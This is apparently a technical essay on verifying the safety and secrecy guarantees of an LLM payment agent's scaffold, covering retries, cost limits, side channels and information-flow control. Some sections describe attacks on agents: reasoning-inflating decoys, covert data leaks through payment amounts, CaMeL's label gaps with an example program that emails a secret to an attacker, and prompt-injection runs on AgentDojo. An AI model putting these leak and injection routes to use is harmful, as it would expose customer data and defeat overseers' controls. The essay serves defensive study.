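An operation is *idempotent* if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Cancelling a background response at OpenAI is idempotent, but sending a payment normally isn't. The sender can make it idempotent by attaching an *idempotency key*, a unique identifier that the payment service stores with the result. If another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result without paying again.

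The scaffold should generate a new key each time its guard accepts a payment and reuse that key whenever it resends the payment. Each increase in `spent` then corresponds to one key, and each key to at most one transfer. This restores the invariant paid ≤ spent, and the scaffold can keep trying until the payment goes through. This guarantee requires the service to store each key for as long as a retry might arrive.

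The model must not choose the idempotency key. Havoc allows it to request the same payment again with a different key, and the service would pay twice. This can happen by accident, because resending a prompt makes the model generate a new reply, possibly with different arguments.

The connector protocol leaves this problem to developers. Its July 2026 version removed sessions, so a server that needs to remember something between calls issues an identifier called a handle. *Key Changes* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) suggests having the model pass the handle back as an ordinary tool argument in later requests. A payment service could issue a handle for each draft payment and carry out each draft only once, but the model could still create two drafts for one invoice.

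The US National Security Agency warned in May 2026 guidance that the protocol does not itself enforce idempotency, according to a TinyFish newsletter. Anthropic's documented request fields for its connector don't include a separate idempotency key either, so a key would have to go among the tool's arguments, which the model writes. For payments, it is therefore safer for the scaffold to run the connector itself and set the key.

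If the service doesn't support keys, the scaffold can use *at-most-once execution*, sending each payment once and not retrying after an ambiguous failure. This restores S1 without support from the service, but some invoices may stay unpaid until someone checks with the bank. The programmer must also turn off automatic retries in every library the call passes through, which Anthropic's client library allows.

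Gloo, which offers developers access to language models, similarly recommends that if a stream breaks after the reply has requested a tool with side effects, the application should report the interruption and not continue automatically. According to Anthropic's advice on streams, a scaffold can ask the model to continue from the last piece of text, but it cannot recover part of a tool request. The model may therefore write the request again, and if a callback had already made the payment, the new request would look like a new payment.

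A programmer who cannot turn off the retries could make the guard count every payment three times, once for each possible attempt. S1 would hold again, but the agent could not pay any invoice above $333.

None of these measures helps if the scaffold crashes and loses its record of what it has sent. To prevent this, it can *record its intent* by saving the payee, amount and key to disk before sending the payment, and add the result afterwards. After a restart, it sets `spent` to the sum of all recorded payments except those the bank definitely rejected. This restores paid ≤ spent. If the scaffold saved the record only after the payment, a crash in between would leave no record of the $600, and the restarted agent could spend it again.

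The record alone does not prevent duplicate payments. After a restart, the scaffold may find an entry for $600 with no result and be unable to determine whether the bank received the request. If the payment has an idempotency key, the scaffold can safely send it again. Otherwise, it has to query the bank or leave the invoice for a person to settle. The record, like the file that holds the total, must be stored where the model's code tool cannot change it.

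## Output size, response time and cost

The Outcome type covers every way a model call can end, but a proof also depends on assumptions about the machine that runs the scaffold. In Dafny, a string can have any finite length, memory never runs out and appending to a log always succeeds. The proof of S1 therefore covers a one-gigabyte reply, but the deployed parser may run out of memory reading it.

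The error is in the description of the scaffold, which includes behaviour that the real machine cannot deliver. Assuming less about the model call would not help, because havoc already allows the gigabyte reply. Response time causes a similar gap, since the state machine that Moon and Varshney verified has no clock.

### Limiting length before parsing

If a huge reply crashes the parser and the program stops, S1 holds for that run, just as it does when a call hangs. A failure that lets the program continue is more dangerous. Suppose that before each payment, the scaffold writes a log entry containing the intended payment and the model's full reply, but the logging service silently discards entries above 256 kilobytes. The model returns 300 kilobytes of explanation and a payment of $600, and the scaffold pays. If the scaffold then crashes and restarts, it finds no record of the $600 and can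 pay another $1,000. The verifier accepts this program because the proof assumes that every entry is saved.

The remedy is to enforce a length limit before any other code handles the reply:

```
raw := ReceiveUpTo(200000)
if raw = TooLong: outcome := CutOff
else:             outcome := Parse(raw)
```

ReceiveUpTo counts bytes as they arrive and stops at the limit. A program that stores the whole reply before measuring it has already used the memory. The count must also apply after decompression, because one megabyte of compressed data can expand to about a gigabyte.

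The proof still has to cover every string up to 200,000 bytes. Longer strings go to the CutOff branch, where no money moves. An engineer can test the remaining assumption, that the parser, log and memory on the real machine can handle 200,000 bytes. The test should include awkward replies as well as long ones. For example, a parser that calls itself at every opening bracket may fail on 100,000 brackets in a row.

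Each reply also becomes part of `history`, which has to fit into the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. OpenAI's *Compare models* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens and a maximum output of 128,000 for the company's most capable model. Eight visible replies of that length would nearly fill the window. The scaffold should therefore limit the total length of `history` too, including the files it has read, and stop when the next request would not fit.

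### An approval that expires during the call

Suppose the company adds a rule that the agent may pay only within 60 seconds of a manager's approval. The variable `granted` holds the time of the latest approval, and a programmer writes:

```
valid := Now() <= granted + 60
action := CallModel(history)
if valid and action = Pay(payee, amount) and amount > 0 and spent + amount <= 1000:
    spent := spent + amount
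    result := SendPayment(payee, amount)
```

The manager approves a payment at 10:00:00, and the approval expires at 10:01:00. The scaffold checks the approval at 10:00:05 and sets `valid` to true. The model call then takes 90 seconds, so the scaffold pays at 10:01:35, 35 seconds after the approval expired. If the proof represents the clock by a variable `now` and replaces the call with `action := *`, `now` does not change during the call, and the verifier accepts the program.

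The stand-in for the call therefore has to advance the clock by an arbitrary amount:

```
action := *
elapsed := *
assume elapsed >= 0
now := now + elapsed
```

The proof now fails because the verifier can choose 90 for `elapsed`. It succeeds once the programmer moves the check `Now() <= granted + 60` to the guard after the call. If the manager can withdraw an approval, the scaffold must also reread `granted` there. The `assume` line requires a clock that never runs backwards, but the ordinary system clock may run backwards when someone corrects it.

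As with an expiring lease, the program can still stall between the check and the payment. The scaffold can send the expiry time with the payment so that the bank can refuse it if it arrives late. If the bank won't check the expiry time, the company needs a proven upper limit on the delay to subtract from the 60 seconds.

Long delays are common enough to plan for. Anthropic warns in *Extended thinking* that requests with more than 32,000 tokens of reasoning can run into timeouts and connection limits. OpenAI offers discounts on background requests with completion windows of two or eight hours, according to its price list, *Flagship models*.

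Delay can break S1, because the hand proof treats one run as one day. Suppose a call starts at 23:50 on Monday and returns at 00:10 on Tuesday with a payment of $60. Monday's run still has room under its limit, so it makes the payment on Tuesday. Tuesday's run then starts with `spent` at 0 and pays $1,000, bringing Tuesday's total to $1,060. The program can prevent this by checking the date after each call and stopping if it differs from the run's start date, as long as the payment also goes out before midnight.

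Programmers use the term *time of check to time of use* for the general problem of a program checking something that then changes before the program acts. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tested language-model agents for this problem on 66 realistic tasks. Rewriting the prompt, monitoring the checked state, and fusing tools so that the check and the action happen together reduced the share of executed runs with such a vulnerability from 12 to 8 per cent when all three were combined. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes later work that found the same weakness in ten open-source browser agents, where a web page can change after the agent plans an action but before it carries it out. A guard that runs after the call, by contrast, applies to every reply.

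### What 50 calls can cost

The company may also want to limit what it pays for the model itself. A limit of fifty calls a day doesn't do this by itself, because providers charge by the token. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*, Claude Fable 5.2 both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The table applies these prices to OpenAI's published maximum sizes and to two smaller calls, leaving out tools and any charges or discounts for caching.

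| Size of each call | One call | 50 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens in, 1,000 out | $0.12 | $6 |
| Scaffold's limits: 50,000 in, 4,096 out | $0.56 | $28 |
| OpenAI's maximum: 922,000 in, 128,000 out | $12.50 | $625 |

The last row costs about 100 times as much as the first for the same number of calls. If a client library resends each failed request twice and the provider bills every attempt, even the cost in the middle row can rise to about $85.

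Server-side tools add input that the scaffold never sent, so a limit on `history` does not cover it. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 web searches and also bills the results as input tokens, in later search rounds of the same turn and in later turns. Suppose one call makes five searches and each adds 10,000 tokens. The model processes 10,000 tokens of results after the first search, 20,000 after the second, and so on up to 50,000 after the fifth, for a total of 150,000. At the uncached price, these tokens cost $1.20 and the searches cost 5 cents, so limiting the number of searches is not enough to control the cost.

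Anthropic's fetch tool has no separate fee, but a 500-kilobyte research paper comes to about 125,000 tokens, or $1. The `max_content_tokens` setting limits the number of tokens fetched. Code tools can also charge for time. OpenAI's hosted containers cost between 3 cents and $1.92 for a 20-minute session, depending on their memory.

Many models also produce reasoning that the scaffold does not receive. OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output, and its *Reasoning models* notes that they take up space in the context window. Anthropic's *adaptive thinking* says that all the reasoning is billed, even when the reply shows only a summary or nothing. In that document's sample reply, 312 of the 348 billed output tokens are reasoning. A scaffold that estimates its bill from the text it receives could therefore be too low by a factor of about ten.

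### Turning a price into a guard

Only some of the providers' controls can support a proof. Anthropic's `max_tokens` is a hard limit on the output of one request, including reasoning. Anthropic's effort setting is only guidance to the model. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a token allowance for a whole agent task, which is shown to the model as a countdown but is also advisory. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) describes a spending cap that Anthropic enforces on sessions of its hosted agents by pausing a session when it reaches the cap.

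A scaffold can also track a run's usage itself. Docker's *Budget* describes limits on money, tokens and working time for a single run, each of which applies only if the user sets it. The run stops once it has crossed a limit. Since a call's usage is known only afterwards, the final call can take the total over the limit.

To rule that out, the scaffold can reserve the highest possible price before it makes the call, as the invoice agent raises `spent` before it pays. With the limits in the middle row of the table, no server-side tools and automatic retries turned off, $0.57 is enough:

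```
if bill + 0.57 > 20: stop
bill := bill + 0.57
outcome, cost := CallModel(history)
if cost is known: bill := bill - 0.57 + cost
```

The actual charge never exceeds `bill`, and `bill` never exceeds $20. If the call times out, the cost is unknown and the reservation stays in place. At 12 cents a call, the agent can still make more than 160 calls a day.

Recording only successful calls would break this invariant. In *128k output tokens spike on narrative generation calls on gpt-5.2*, a developer reports about 256,000 billed tokens missing from the program's own database. The program retried failed requests, but each failure threw an error before the program saved the usage.

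The guard also depends on accurate billing, since a limit on generated tokens bounds the bill only if the provider charges for the tokens it generated. In *GPT-5.6 charged me way beyond max possible tokens*, a developer reports that OpenAI charged $250 for a single query and similar amounts for several hundred others. This is one customer's account, and the developer had found no resolution.

When a model's reasoning is hidden, customers cannot easily check how much of it they are billed for. *Token Inflation* (2026) examined an auditing method that estimates the amount of reasoning from the final answer. A dishonest provider could raise the estimate by 30 per cent on average by rewriting answers in a longer style, without doing any more reasoning. The company using the model can enforce a limit on the number of calls itself, but a limit in dollars depends partly on the provider billing accurately.

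### Inputs that lengthen the reasoning

An outsider may be able to raise the cost towards its maximum. According to *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), reasoning models sometimes produce long, repetitive reasoning even for a sum such as 2 + 3, and attackers can trigger this behaviour.

*ReasoningBomb* (2026) tested prompts designed to induce long reasoning on ten models, three of them commercial reasoning models. The prompts induced 6.5 to 7 times as much reasoning as ordinary questions, and 1.56 times as much as problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the most demanding of the hand-picked comparisons. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, puts the average response to these prompts at 18,759 output tokens, which would cost 75 cents at $40 per million tokens.

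The same survey describes OverThink, an attack closer to the invoice agent's situation. The attacker places decoy problems in public content that an application later gives to its model, which makes the model use up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens. The model still answers correctly, so nobody reading the replies would notice anything wrong. If an invoice contained such decoys, the reasoning cost of a call that normally uses 500 reasoning tokens could rise from 2 cents to 92 cents.

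With `max_tokens` at 4,096, the output of the same call can't cost more than about 16 cents. But the model may reach the token limit before it requests a payment, which leaves the invoice unpaid. A fraudster can therefore use the limit to delay the work.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

Size and timing are also visible to outsiders. Encryption hides the words of a reply, but each encrypted piece is longer than the original by a constant amount. If the provider streams the reply, anyone on the network path can record the size of each piece and the time between pieces. This does not affect S1, but it matters for S3, because the sizes can depend on the contents of the customer file.

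In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft tested whether packet sizes and timing reveal the topic of a conversation. They wrote 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering and sent each one 100 times to 28 models. They mixed these with up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora and trained classifiers to pick out the target topic from packet sizes and timing alone. They then tested the classifiers on wordings that were not in the training data.

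The measure used to score the classifiers rewards finding the target conversations without raising false alarms, and a perfect score is 100 per cent. The best classifier scored above 97 per cent for 17 of the 28 models. Google's models were more resistant, with scores of 82 to 84 per cent, as were Amazon's Nova models, with scores of 71 to 78 per cent.

McDonald and Bar Or also projected that, for 17 models, a network operator could find 5 to 20 per cent of the target conversations with no false alarms if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic. That projection is fragile, as they partly acknowledge, because an experiment with fewer than 12,000 unrelated questions can hardly distinguish a false-alarm rate of zero from one in 10,000. If the rate were one in 10,000 and the operator found 20 per cent of the targets, only about one in six of its alarms would be correct.

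They tried three countermeasures. Adding random padding to each piece reduced the score for one model from 97.5 to 92.9 per cent. For another model, sending five tokens at a time reduced it from 98.2 to 94.8 per cent, and inserting fake packets reduced it from 98.1 to 93.3 per cent. Both models were versions of GPT-4o mini, for which the countermeasures were unusually ineffective. Sending tokens in groups helped much more with most other models. After they disclosed the problem in June 2025, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced fixes between August and October. Other providers declined or did not reply. All the published scores predate the fixes.

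Weiss and colleagues reconstructed 27 per cent of responses from the lengths of individual tokens and inferred the topic of 53 per cent, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). *SkillWatermark* (2026) describes this method as ineffective now that several providers pad or group their tokens. But *NetEcho* (2025) reports recovering the content of both prompts and replies under current defences, and found padding only at the largest providers. A company therefore can't assume that its traffic reveals nothing because one method fails.

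An agent's pattern of calls also reveals information about its task. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten open models and several thousand runs by teams of agents. Using only the replies' traffic, they were right 67 per cent of the time about which of six kinds of prompt a user had sent, against 17 per cent for guessing. They identified which of ten kinds of task a team was doing with about 85 per cent accuracy. When they watched only one agent, accuracy was 67 to 78 per cent, depending on how the agents were organised.

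The timing and order of activity identified the task in 54 to 59 per cent of cases without any information about sizes, so padding alone would not conceal the task. The team collected these figures under conditions that favoured the observer, running the models on its own server and recording the traffic there, with no network noise and none of the commercial providers' defences.

Under havoc, the length of a reply is also arbitrary, so it can encode information. If an observer can distinguish every length from 1 to 4,096 tokens, the length of one reply conveys up to log2(4,096) = 12 bits. *SkillWatermark* demonstrates a related method, in which text embedded in a skill shapes the agent's traffic to encode information. If a scaffold turns streaming off, the observer sees only the reply's total size and duration. Hiding those as well would require sending replies of uniform size at fixed times,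 and McDonald and Bar Or note that such schemes use much more bandwidth and add delay.

### Shared prompt caches

Providers save computation by storing their intermediate work on a prompt in a prompt cache and reusing it when another prompt begins with the same text. The later request then usually gets a faster response. If customers share the cache, one customer can learn from response times that somebody else has recently sent a particular text, even without access to the network path.

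*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that seven providers, including OpenAI, shared caches between users. Most providers have since separated their caches by account or organisation, according to *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026). Fahey tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found no sharing between accounts that connected directly.

The separation failed when requests went through OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards many customers' requests under its own account, so that they all appeared to the provider to come from one customer. At Groq, every test request from a second user drew on the cache that the first user had filled. At Fireworks, response times gave strong statistical evidence of sharing. The evidence for OpenAI is weak, because only 4.8 per cent of requests showed reuse, below the 50 per cent threshold that Fahey had set for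 detection.

Response time was not always the best sign of cache reuse. In one direct test at Groq, cached requests were slower than uncached ones, and reuse was proved by a field in the reply that counts cached tokens. Fahey tested one model per provider with random text and detected reuse, but did not reconstruct anyone's prompt.

Customers who gave OpenRouter their own provider keys were isolated again. The invoice agent's prompts may contain the customer file, so the company can connect directly to the provider or use its own key through OpenRouter. It also has to confirm that the provider keeps each account's cache separate, because this cannot be verified from the scaffold's code.

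## Secrecy and probability claims that "any value" does not support

Suppose the company has fixed every problem so far, so that the provider runs no tools, nothing else changes the scaffold's variables, the type covers every outcome, and nobody can watch the network traffic. The model call then influences the scaffold only through its return value. A proof under havoc now also holds for the real agent for S1 and S2, but not for S3, the requirement that the contents of the customer file never leave the company. Premise P6 limits the matching argument to trace properties, and S3 is not a trace property.

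### Judging a set of runs

In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) describe a system as the set T of all its runs. A trace property P is the set of acceptable runs, and the system satisfies it if T ⊆ P. A *hyperproperty* H is a set of sets of runs, and the system satisfies it if T ∈ H. One of their examples is a limit of one second on the mean response time over all runs. One run with a three-second delay does not determine whether the system meets this limit, because the other runs may be fast.

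In 1982, Goguen and Meseguer introduced *noninterference*, the requirement that what an observer sees does not depend on a secret. *Formalization of security* (Barthe, 2026) treats it as the baseline policy for secrecy and also for integrity, where it means that untrusted data does not affect trusted components. An auditor cannot check noninterference from one day's record, because a leak and a harmless payment can look the same there. A payment of $437 is a leak if the model returned 437 because a customer's account number starts with those digits, but not if the agent would have made the same payment whatever the customer file contained.

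For a program that can produce several outputs, "does not depend on a secret" can mean at least three things:

- Same possibilities: the set of possible outputs is the same for every value of the secret.
- Same output: any two runs that start with the same public data look the same to the observer. This is called *observational determinism*.
- Same probabilities: each output is equally likely whatever the secret is.

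Havoc tells a verifier which outputs are possible, so it is tempting to check the first version.

### One secret bit

Consider a scaffold that sends the model a secret bit h and publishes the reply:

```
reply := CallModel("The secret bit is " + h + ". Answer 0 or 1.")
Publish(reply)
```

The parser always returns 0 or 1. The table compares havoc with two models that the company might actually be calling.

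| What answers the call | Output when h = 0 | Output when h = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Havoc | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| A model that repeats the bit | 0 | 1 |
| A model that repeats the bit 99 per cent of the time | Usually 0, sometimes 1 | Usually 1, sometimes 0 |

Under havoc, both outputs are possible for either secret, so the check for "same possibilities" passes. The model in the second row reveals the bit every time, even though havoc over-approximates it. If we write each run as a pair (h, output), the havoc program has the runs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), and the real program has only (0,0) and (1,1). The output is uninformative under havoc because of the runs (0,1) and (1,0), which the real program lacks.

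With the model in the third row, the real program itself passes the check for "same possibilities", although anyone who reads the output can guess the bit correctly 99 per cent of the time.

### The refinement paradox

*Refinement* means replacing a program with one that has fewer behaviours, such as replacing havoc with a real model. Jeremy Jacob described in the late 1980s how refinement can destroy secrecy, and McLean made the same observation about a wide class of security properties in 1994. Morgan's *The Shadow Knows* (2005) gives the shortest form of this "refinement paradox". The program "choose v from T" reveals nothing about a hidden variable h, but ordinary refinement allows a programmer to replace it with `v := h`, which reveals h completely.

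Morgan adds a third component to the program's state, the set of values that h could still have as far as the observer can tell. A refinement may enlarge this set but not shrink it. In the example above, publishing an arbitrary bit leaves the set at {0, 1}. Publishing h when it is 0 shrinks the set to {0}, so Morgan's rules reject replacing the arbitrary bit with h. This works because in Morgan's semantics an arbitrary choice between two statements cannot depend on hidden variables. The output of a model that has the secret in its prompt can depend on the secret, so this kind of arbitrary choice would not correctly represent the call.

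Clarkson and Schneider show that the hyperproperties that survive refinement are the *subset-closed* ones, meaning that if a system satisfies one, so does any system whose runs are a subset of that system's runs. These include every trace property and every *safety hyperproperty*, which is one whose violation shows up in finitely many unfinished runs and cannot be undone by continuing those runs or adding others. Observational determinism is a safety hyperproperty because two runs with the same public start and different outputs violate it whatever else the system does.

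Lamport and Schneider (2021) explain the difference with quantifiers in *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA*. Refinement preserves a requirement of the form "for all runs a and b, ..." but may break one of the form "for all runs a and b there exists a run c ...", because it may remove c. "Same possibilities" has the second form. If (0,0) and (1,1) are possible runs, (0,1) must be possible too, but the model that repeats the bit never produces it.

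### Two runs that share an oracle

Havoc is therefore sound for observational determinism. A verifier can prove observational determinism by *self-composition*, in which it runs two copies of the scaffold with different secrets and the same public data, and proves that their outputs agree. This turns a comparison between runs into a trace property of the pair. Clarkson and Schneider extend the method to every safety hyperproperty whose violations involve at most a fixed number of runs.

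With a separate havoc in each copy, the one-bit program correctly fails the proof because one copy may receive 0 and the other 1. But a harmless program fails too. Suppose a scaffold asks the model for an advertising slogan, with no secret in the prompt, and publishes the answer. The two copies may receive different slogans, so their outputs may differ. Under havoc, a scaffold can pass only if its public output does not depend on the model's answer.

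The repair is to make the reply depend only on the call number and the conversation. Both copies use the same oracle o, which returns o(i, c) for call number i with conversation c. The two copies of the slogan program send the same conversation at the same call number, so they receive the same slogan and the proof succeeds. In the one-bit program the conversations differ, so some oracle returns 0 for one and 1 for the other, and the proof fails. Including the call number allows a repeated prompt to receive different replies, which a Dafny function of the conversation alone would rule out.

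The scheme also covers sampled replies, because sampling them is equivalent to drawing an oracle at random in advance. If the two copies agree for every oracle, and the probability of drawing each oracle does not depend on the secret, then both secrets lead to the same distribution of outputs.

An agent's output can reveal a secret even if the scaffold's own code ignores it. *PACE* (2026), which studies how to enforce limits on agents that use tools, considers an output that ordinary code computes from inputs v. A verifier can prove that, given the same v, the code returns the same result for both values of the secret. But if a model that has seen the secret chooses v, the output can still reveal it. *PACE* therefore also needs to assume that the model's choice of v does not depend on the secret, which amounts to noninterference of the model itself.

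The invoice agent has this problem. Its spending guard never reads the customer file, but the amounts come from a model that may have read it. Exactly 2^1000 sequences of whole-dollar payments total at most $1,000, because 2^(n−1) sequences add up to n dollars for each n from 1 to 1,000, and one sequence contains no payments. If a fraudster controls one of the suppliers and the agent has no turn limit, the payments can therefore carry 1,000 bits a day to that supplier without violating S1.

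### Labels on values and conversations

*Information-flow control* applies the same principle while the program runs. Each value has a label, such as "public" or "secret", and a result's label is at least as restrictive as the label of every input. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this to model calls in a system called FIDES. Nobody can tell which parts of a prompt influenced a reply, so FIDES gives the reply the combined label of every part. A label can also list the people who may read a value. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a reply to a prompt that contains both.

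The rule is easy to apply but restrictive. Once the invoice agent has read the customer file, `history` is secret, and so is every later reply. Under strict noninterference, the agent could no longer make payments whose payee or amount came from the model, because the suppliers would see those payments.

LLMbda, the small programming language for agents whose oracle came up earlier, gives the programmer a way round this. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, make the conversation with the model part of the program's state and give it a label of its own. Four operations act on it:

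- `send e` adds the value of e to the conversation. The conversation's new label combines its old one with every label inside that value.
- `recv` samples a reply to the conversation and adds it. The program parses the reply, possibly as code, and evaluates it under the conversation's label.
- `fork e` runs e on the current conversation and then restores the conversation to what it was before. The result of e keeps its label.
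- `clear` empties the conversation and lowers its label as far as the current branch of the program allows.

In simplified notation, a program could use them like this:

```
overdue := fork (clear; send "Is this account overdue? " + customer; recv)
send "Write a payment reminder that names nobody."
letter  := recv
```

If `customer` is secret, so is `overdue`. But the main conversation is as public after the fork as it was before, so the program may publish `letter`. If the first question had gone into the main conversation, `letter` would have been secret too.

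The language must also account for messages the program did not send, because their absence can reveal a secret. Suppose a program tells the model that x is false, then sends "Set x = true" only if a secret bit is 1, and finally asks for x. If the language did nothing more than raise the conversation's label to secret when the message is sent, the conversation would stay public when the bit is 0, and the public answer "false" would reveal the bit. LLMbda therefore keeps a label for the branch it is executing, and it stops the program when a secret branch tries to write to a public conversation.

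### A theorem that ignores hanging

Stopping the program can leak information, because an observer may notice that no answer came. LLMbda's guarantee, like most in this area, is *termination-insensitive*, meaning it does not rule out leaks through whether a program finishes.

Let m be the highest label an observer may see. Two starting points (C₀, e₀) and (C₁, e₁), each a conversation and a program, are indistinguishable, written ∼ₘ, if they differ only in what m hides. Running them produces two distributions over what the observer sees at the end, μ₀ and μ₁. Their probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the missing part is the chance that the program never finishes or that a label check stops it. The theorem is

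if C₀ ∼ₘ C₁ and e₀ ∼ₘ e₁, then μ₀ ⌣ μ₁.

The symbol ⌣ means "compatible". Two distributions μ₀ and μ₁ are compatible if some distribution ω, with total probability at most 1, gives every result at least as much probability as each of them does. The model that repeats a secret bit fails this test because μ₀ gives output 0 probability 1 and μ₁ gives output 1 probability 1, so ω would need a total probability of at least 2.

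In one program that passes, the model answers a public question with A or B, each with probability one half. If h is 1 and the answer is A, the program loops forever. Otherwise it publishes the answer.

| | A | B | Never finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ₀ (h = 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| μ₁ (h = 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ω | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |

The two distributions are compatible, but an observer who sees A knows that h is 0. Garby and colleagues first tried requiring equal probabilities among the runs that finish, then abandoned that definition. That definition would reject this program, which always publishes B when it finishes with h = 1, even though the program's only flaw is that it sometimes hangs.

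Compatibility limits how far apart the two distributions can be. Let Δ be half the sum of |μ₀(q) − μ₁(q)| over all results q, and let d₀ and d₁ be the two chances of not finishing. The smallest possible ω gives each result the larger of its two probabilities. Since the larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half their difference, ω has a total of 1 − (d₀ + d₁)/2 + Δ. This is at most 1 exactly when

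Δ ≤ (d₀ + d₁)/2.

In the example, both sides equal 0.25. If a program always finishes, the right side is zero and the two distributions must be the same.

The proof constructs ω by running programs under modified rules. As soon as a computation's label becomes too secret for the observer, the modified run skips that computation and returns an empty value. A skipped computation cannot hang, so the modified run finishes at least as often as the real one. The modified run also never reads the secret, so it gives the same ω for both starting points.

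The theorem covers every program in the language, including code that the model writes during a run. The Lean proof assistant has checked the proof, and the verified interpreter is the same program that calls the model. A second theorem shows that `endorse`, an operation that relabels untrusted data as trusted, cannot weaken secrecy. Both guarantees depend on the programmer labelling the data sources correctly.

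### A provider that remembers

In LLMbda, the probability of a reply depends only on the conversation. This assumption is false if the provider stores facts from one conversation and uses them in another.

The payment-reminder program can leak a customer's name if the provider saves notes about the user after every exchange. The forked conversation contains a customer's record, and the provider notes the customer's name. The next request asks for a letter that names nobody, but the provider adds its notes to the prompt, and the returned letter contains the name. LLMbda labels the letter public. `fork` and `clear` removed the record from the conversation but don't affect the provider's notes.

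Hidden memory was harmless to S1, but a proof of secrecy has to restrict what a reply can depend on, and hidden memory lets a reply depend on earlier conversations too. The company therefore has to turn off any memory that conversations share, or treat everything the provider might remember as part of each later prompt. If it does the latter, it has to treat every conversation after a secret one as secret for as long as the memory lasts.

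Another option is to include the memory in the model of the system, as *PerMIT* (2026) does to protect agents from corrupted memories. Its proofs treat the language model as an arbitrary function of its earlier operations, the replies to them, some random draws and a defined view of the stored data. The system computes that view from approved entries only, so two runs that differ only in unapproved entries produce the same transcript. A secrecy version of this integrity result would need a view computed only from public entries, and it would still fail if the provider kept its own memory outside that view.

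### Two leaks in CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, presents CaMeL, a defence against *prompt injection*, in which instructions hidden in data take over an agent. CaMeL uses the *dual-LLM pattern*, which Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model writes a program from the user's request without reading untrusted data, and a quarantined model reads that data but cannot call tools. CaMeL's interpreter runs the program and tracks labels.

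Garby and colleagues found that the tracking has gaps. One of them follows a pattern that Fenton described in 1974:

```
tmp := true;  rich := true
if balance > threshold: tmp := false
if tmp: rich := false
if rich: SendEmail("m@evil.com", "rich!")
```

If the balance is above the threshold, `tmp` becomes false and secret. The program then skips the assignment to `rich`, so `rich` stays true and public, and the email goes out. If the balance is lower, no email goes out. CaMeL raises a variable's label only on the branch that the program takes, so it leaves `rich` public even though skipping the assignment reveals that the balance is above the threshold.

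The other leak comes from retries. When a program fails, ordinary Python code outside CaMeL's interpreter starts another attempt. The new attempt starts with clean labels even though it depends on the error from the last one. Whether the security policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can leak one bit. An attacker could make the first attempt break the policy only if the first bit of an account number is 1, use the second attempt to test the second bit, and so on. For a ten-digit number, 34 attempts are enough. CaMeL censors error messages to reduce the risk, but this gives no formal guarantee.

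Birgisson and Sabelfeld (2011), in *Multi-run security*, showed how fast such a leak can be. They wrote a program that loops forever if a chosen bit of a secret is 1, and a checking tool for Java accepted it. By rerunning the program with a different bit chosen each time, they extracted one bit a second on an ordinary desktop computer, which is fast enough to extract a 16-digit card number in less than a minute.

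A single run leaks a secret much more slowly. In *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*, Askarov, Hunt and colleagues describe a program that prints 0, 1, 2 and so on and hangs when it reaches the secret. It satisfies the termination-insensitive definition but reveals the whole secret to anyone who notices where it stopped. They also prove that no program satisfying the definition can leak a secret fundamentally faster than this kind of brute-force search. At 1,000 numbers a second, counting through all ten-digit account numbers takes about 116 days. A termination-insensitive theorem may therefore be good enough for one run of an agent, but not for a loop that restarts the agent freely and discards the labels.

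Birgisson and Sabelfeld prevent the fast attack by not letting a combination of secret and attacker-controlled data determine whether a program finishes. Randori, an agent that Garby and colleagues wrote in LLMbda, does its retries in a practice phase, where it repairs its program against simulated data that contains no secrets. It then runs the finished program on the real data.

### FIDES, CaMeL and LLMbda compared

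Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES guarantees *explicit secrecy*, which is weaker than noninterference. Explicit secrecy requires a program's public effects along a fixed execution path to be the same for every secret, but the choice of path may still depend on the secret. Suppose an agent refreshes one public web page when a customer is overdue and another when the customer is not. Neither request contains secret data, but an observer who sees which page the agent refreshed learns whether the customer is overdue. Full noninterference would in effect forbid any publicly visible tool call after the agent has read a secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive for practical use. Their proof assumes that the model is deterministic and does not cover timing or packet lengths.

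To avoid making the whole conversation secret, FIDES can store a tool's result in a variable and show the model only the variable's name. A separate model can answer a question about the contents in a fixed format. A policy may then release a yes-or-no answer because it carries only one bit. But if an agent releases 40 such answers in a day, together they can carry more information than a ten-digit account number.

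| System | What its designers prove about secrecy | Programs covered | Assumption about the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMbda | Probabilistic noninterference, except for leaks through not finishing | Every program in the language | Replies depend only on the conversation |
| FIDES | Explicit secrecy | One agent loop with any tools | Deterministic |
| CaMeL | No comparable theorem | – | – |

Garby and colleagues tested Randori on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. They ran 16 tasks against nine attacks each, with three models and three repetitions, for a total of 1,296 attacked runs. Two attacks succeeded, both on a task in which the user asks the agent to make whatever payment a file specifies and the attacker has replaced the file. Randori had endorsed the file's contents as trusted, and the attack failed without `endorse`.

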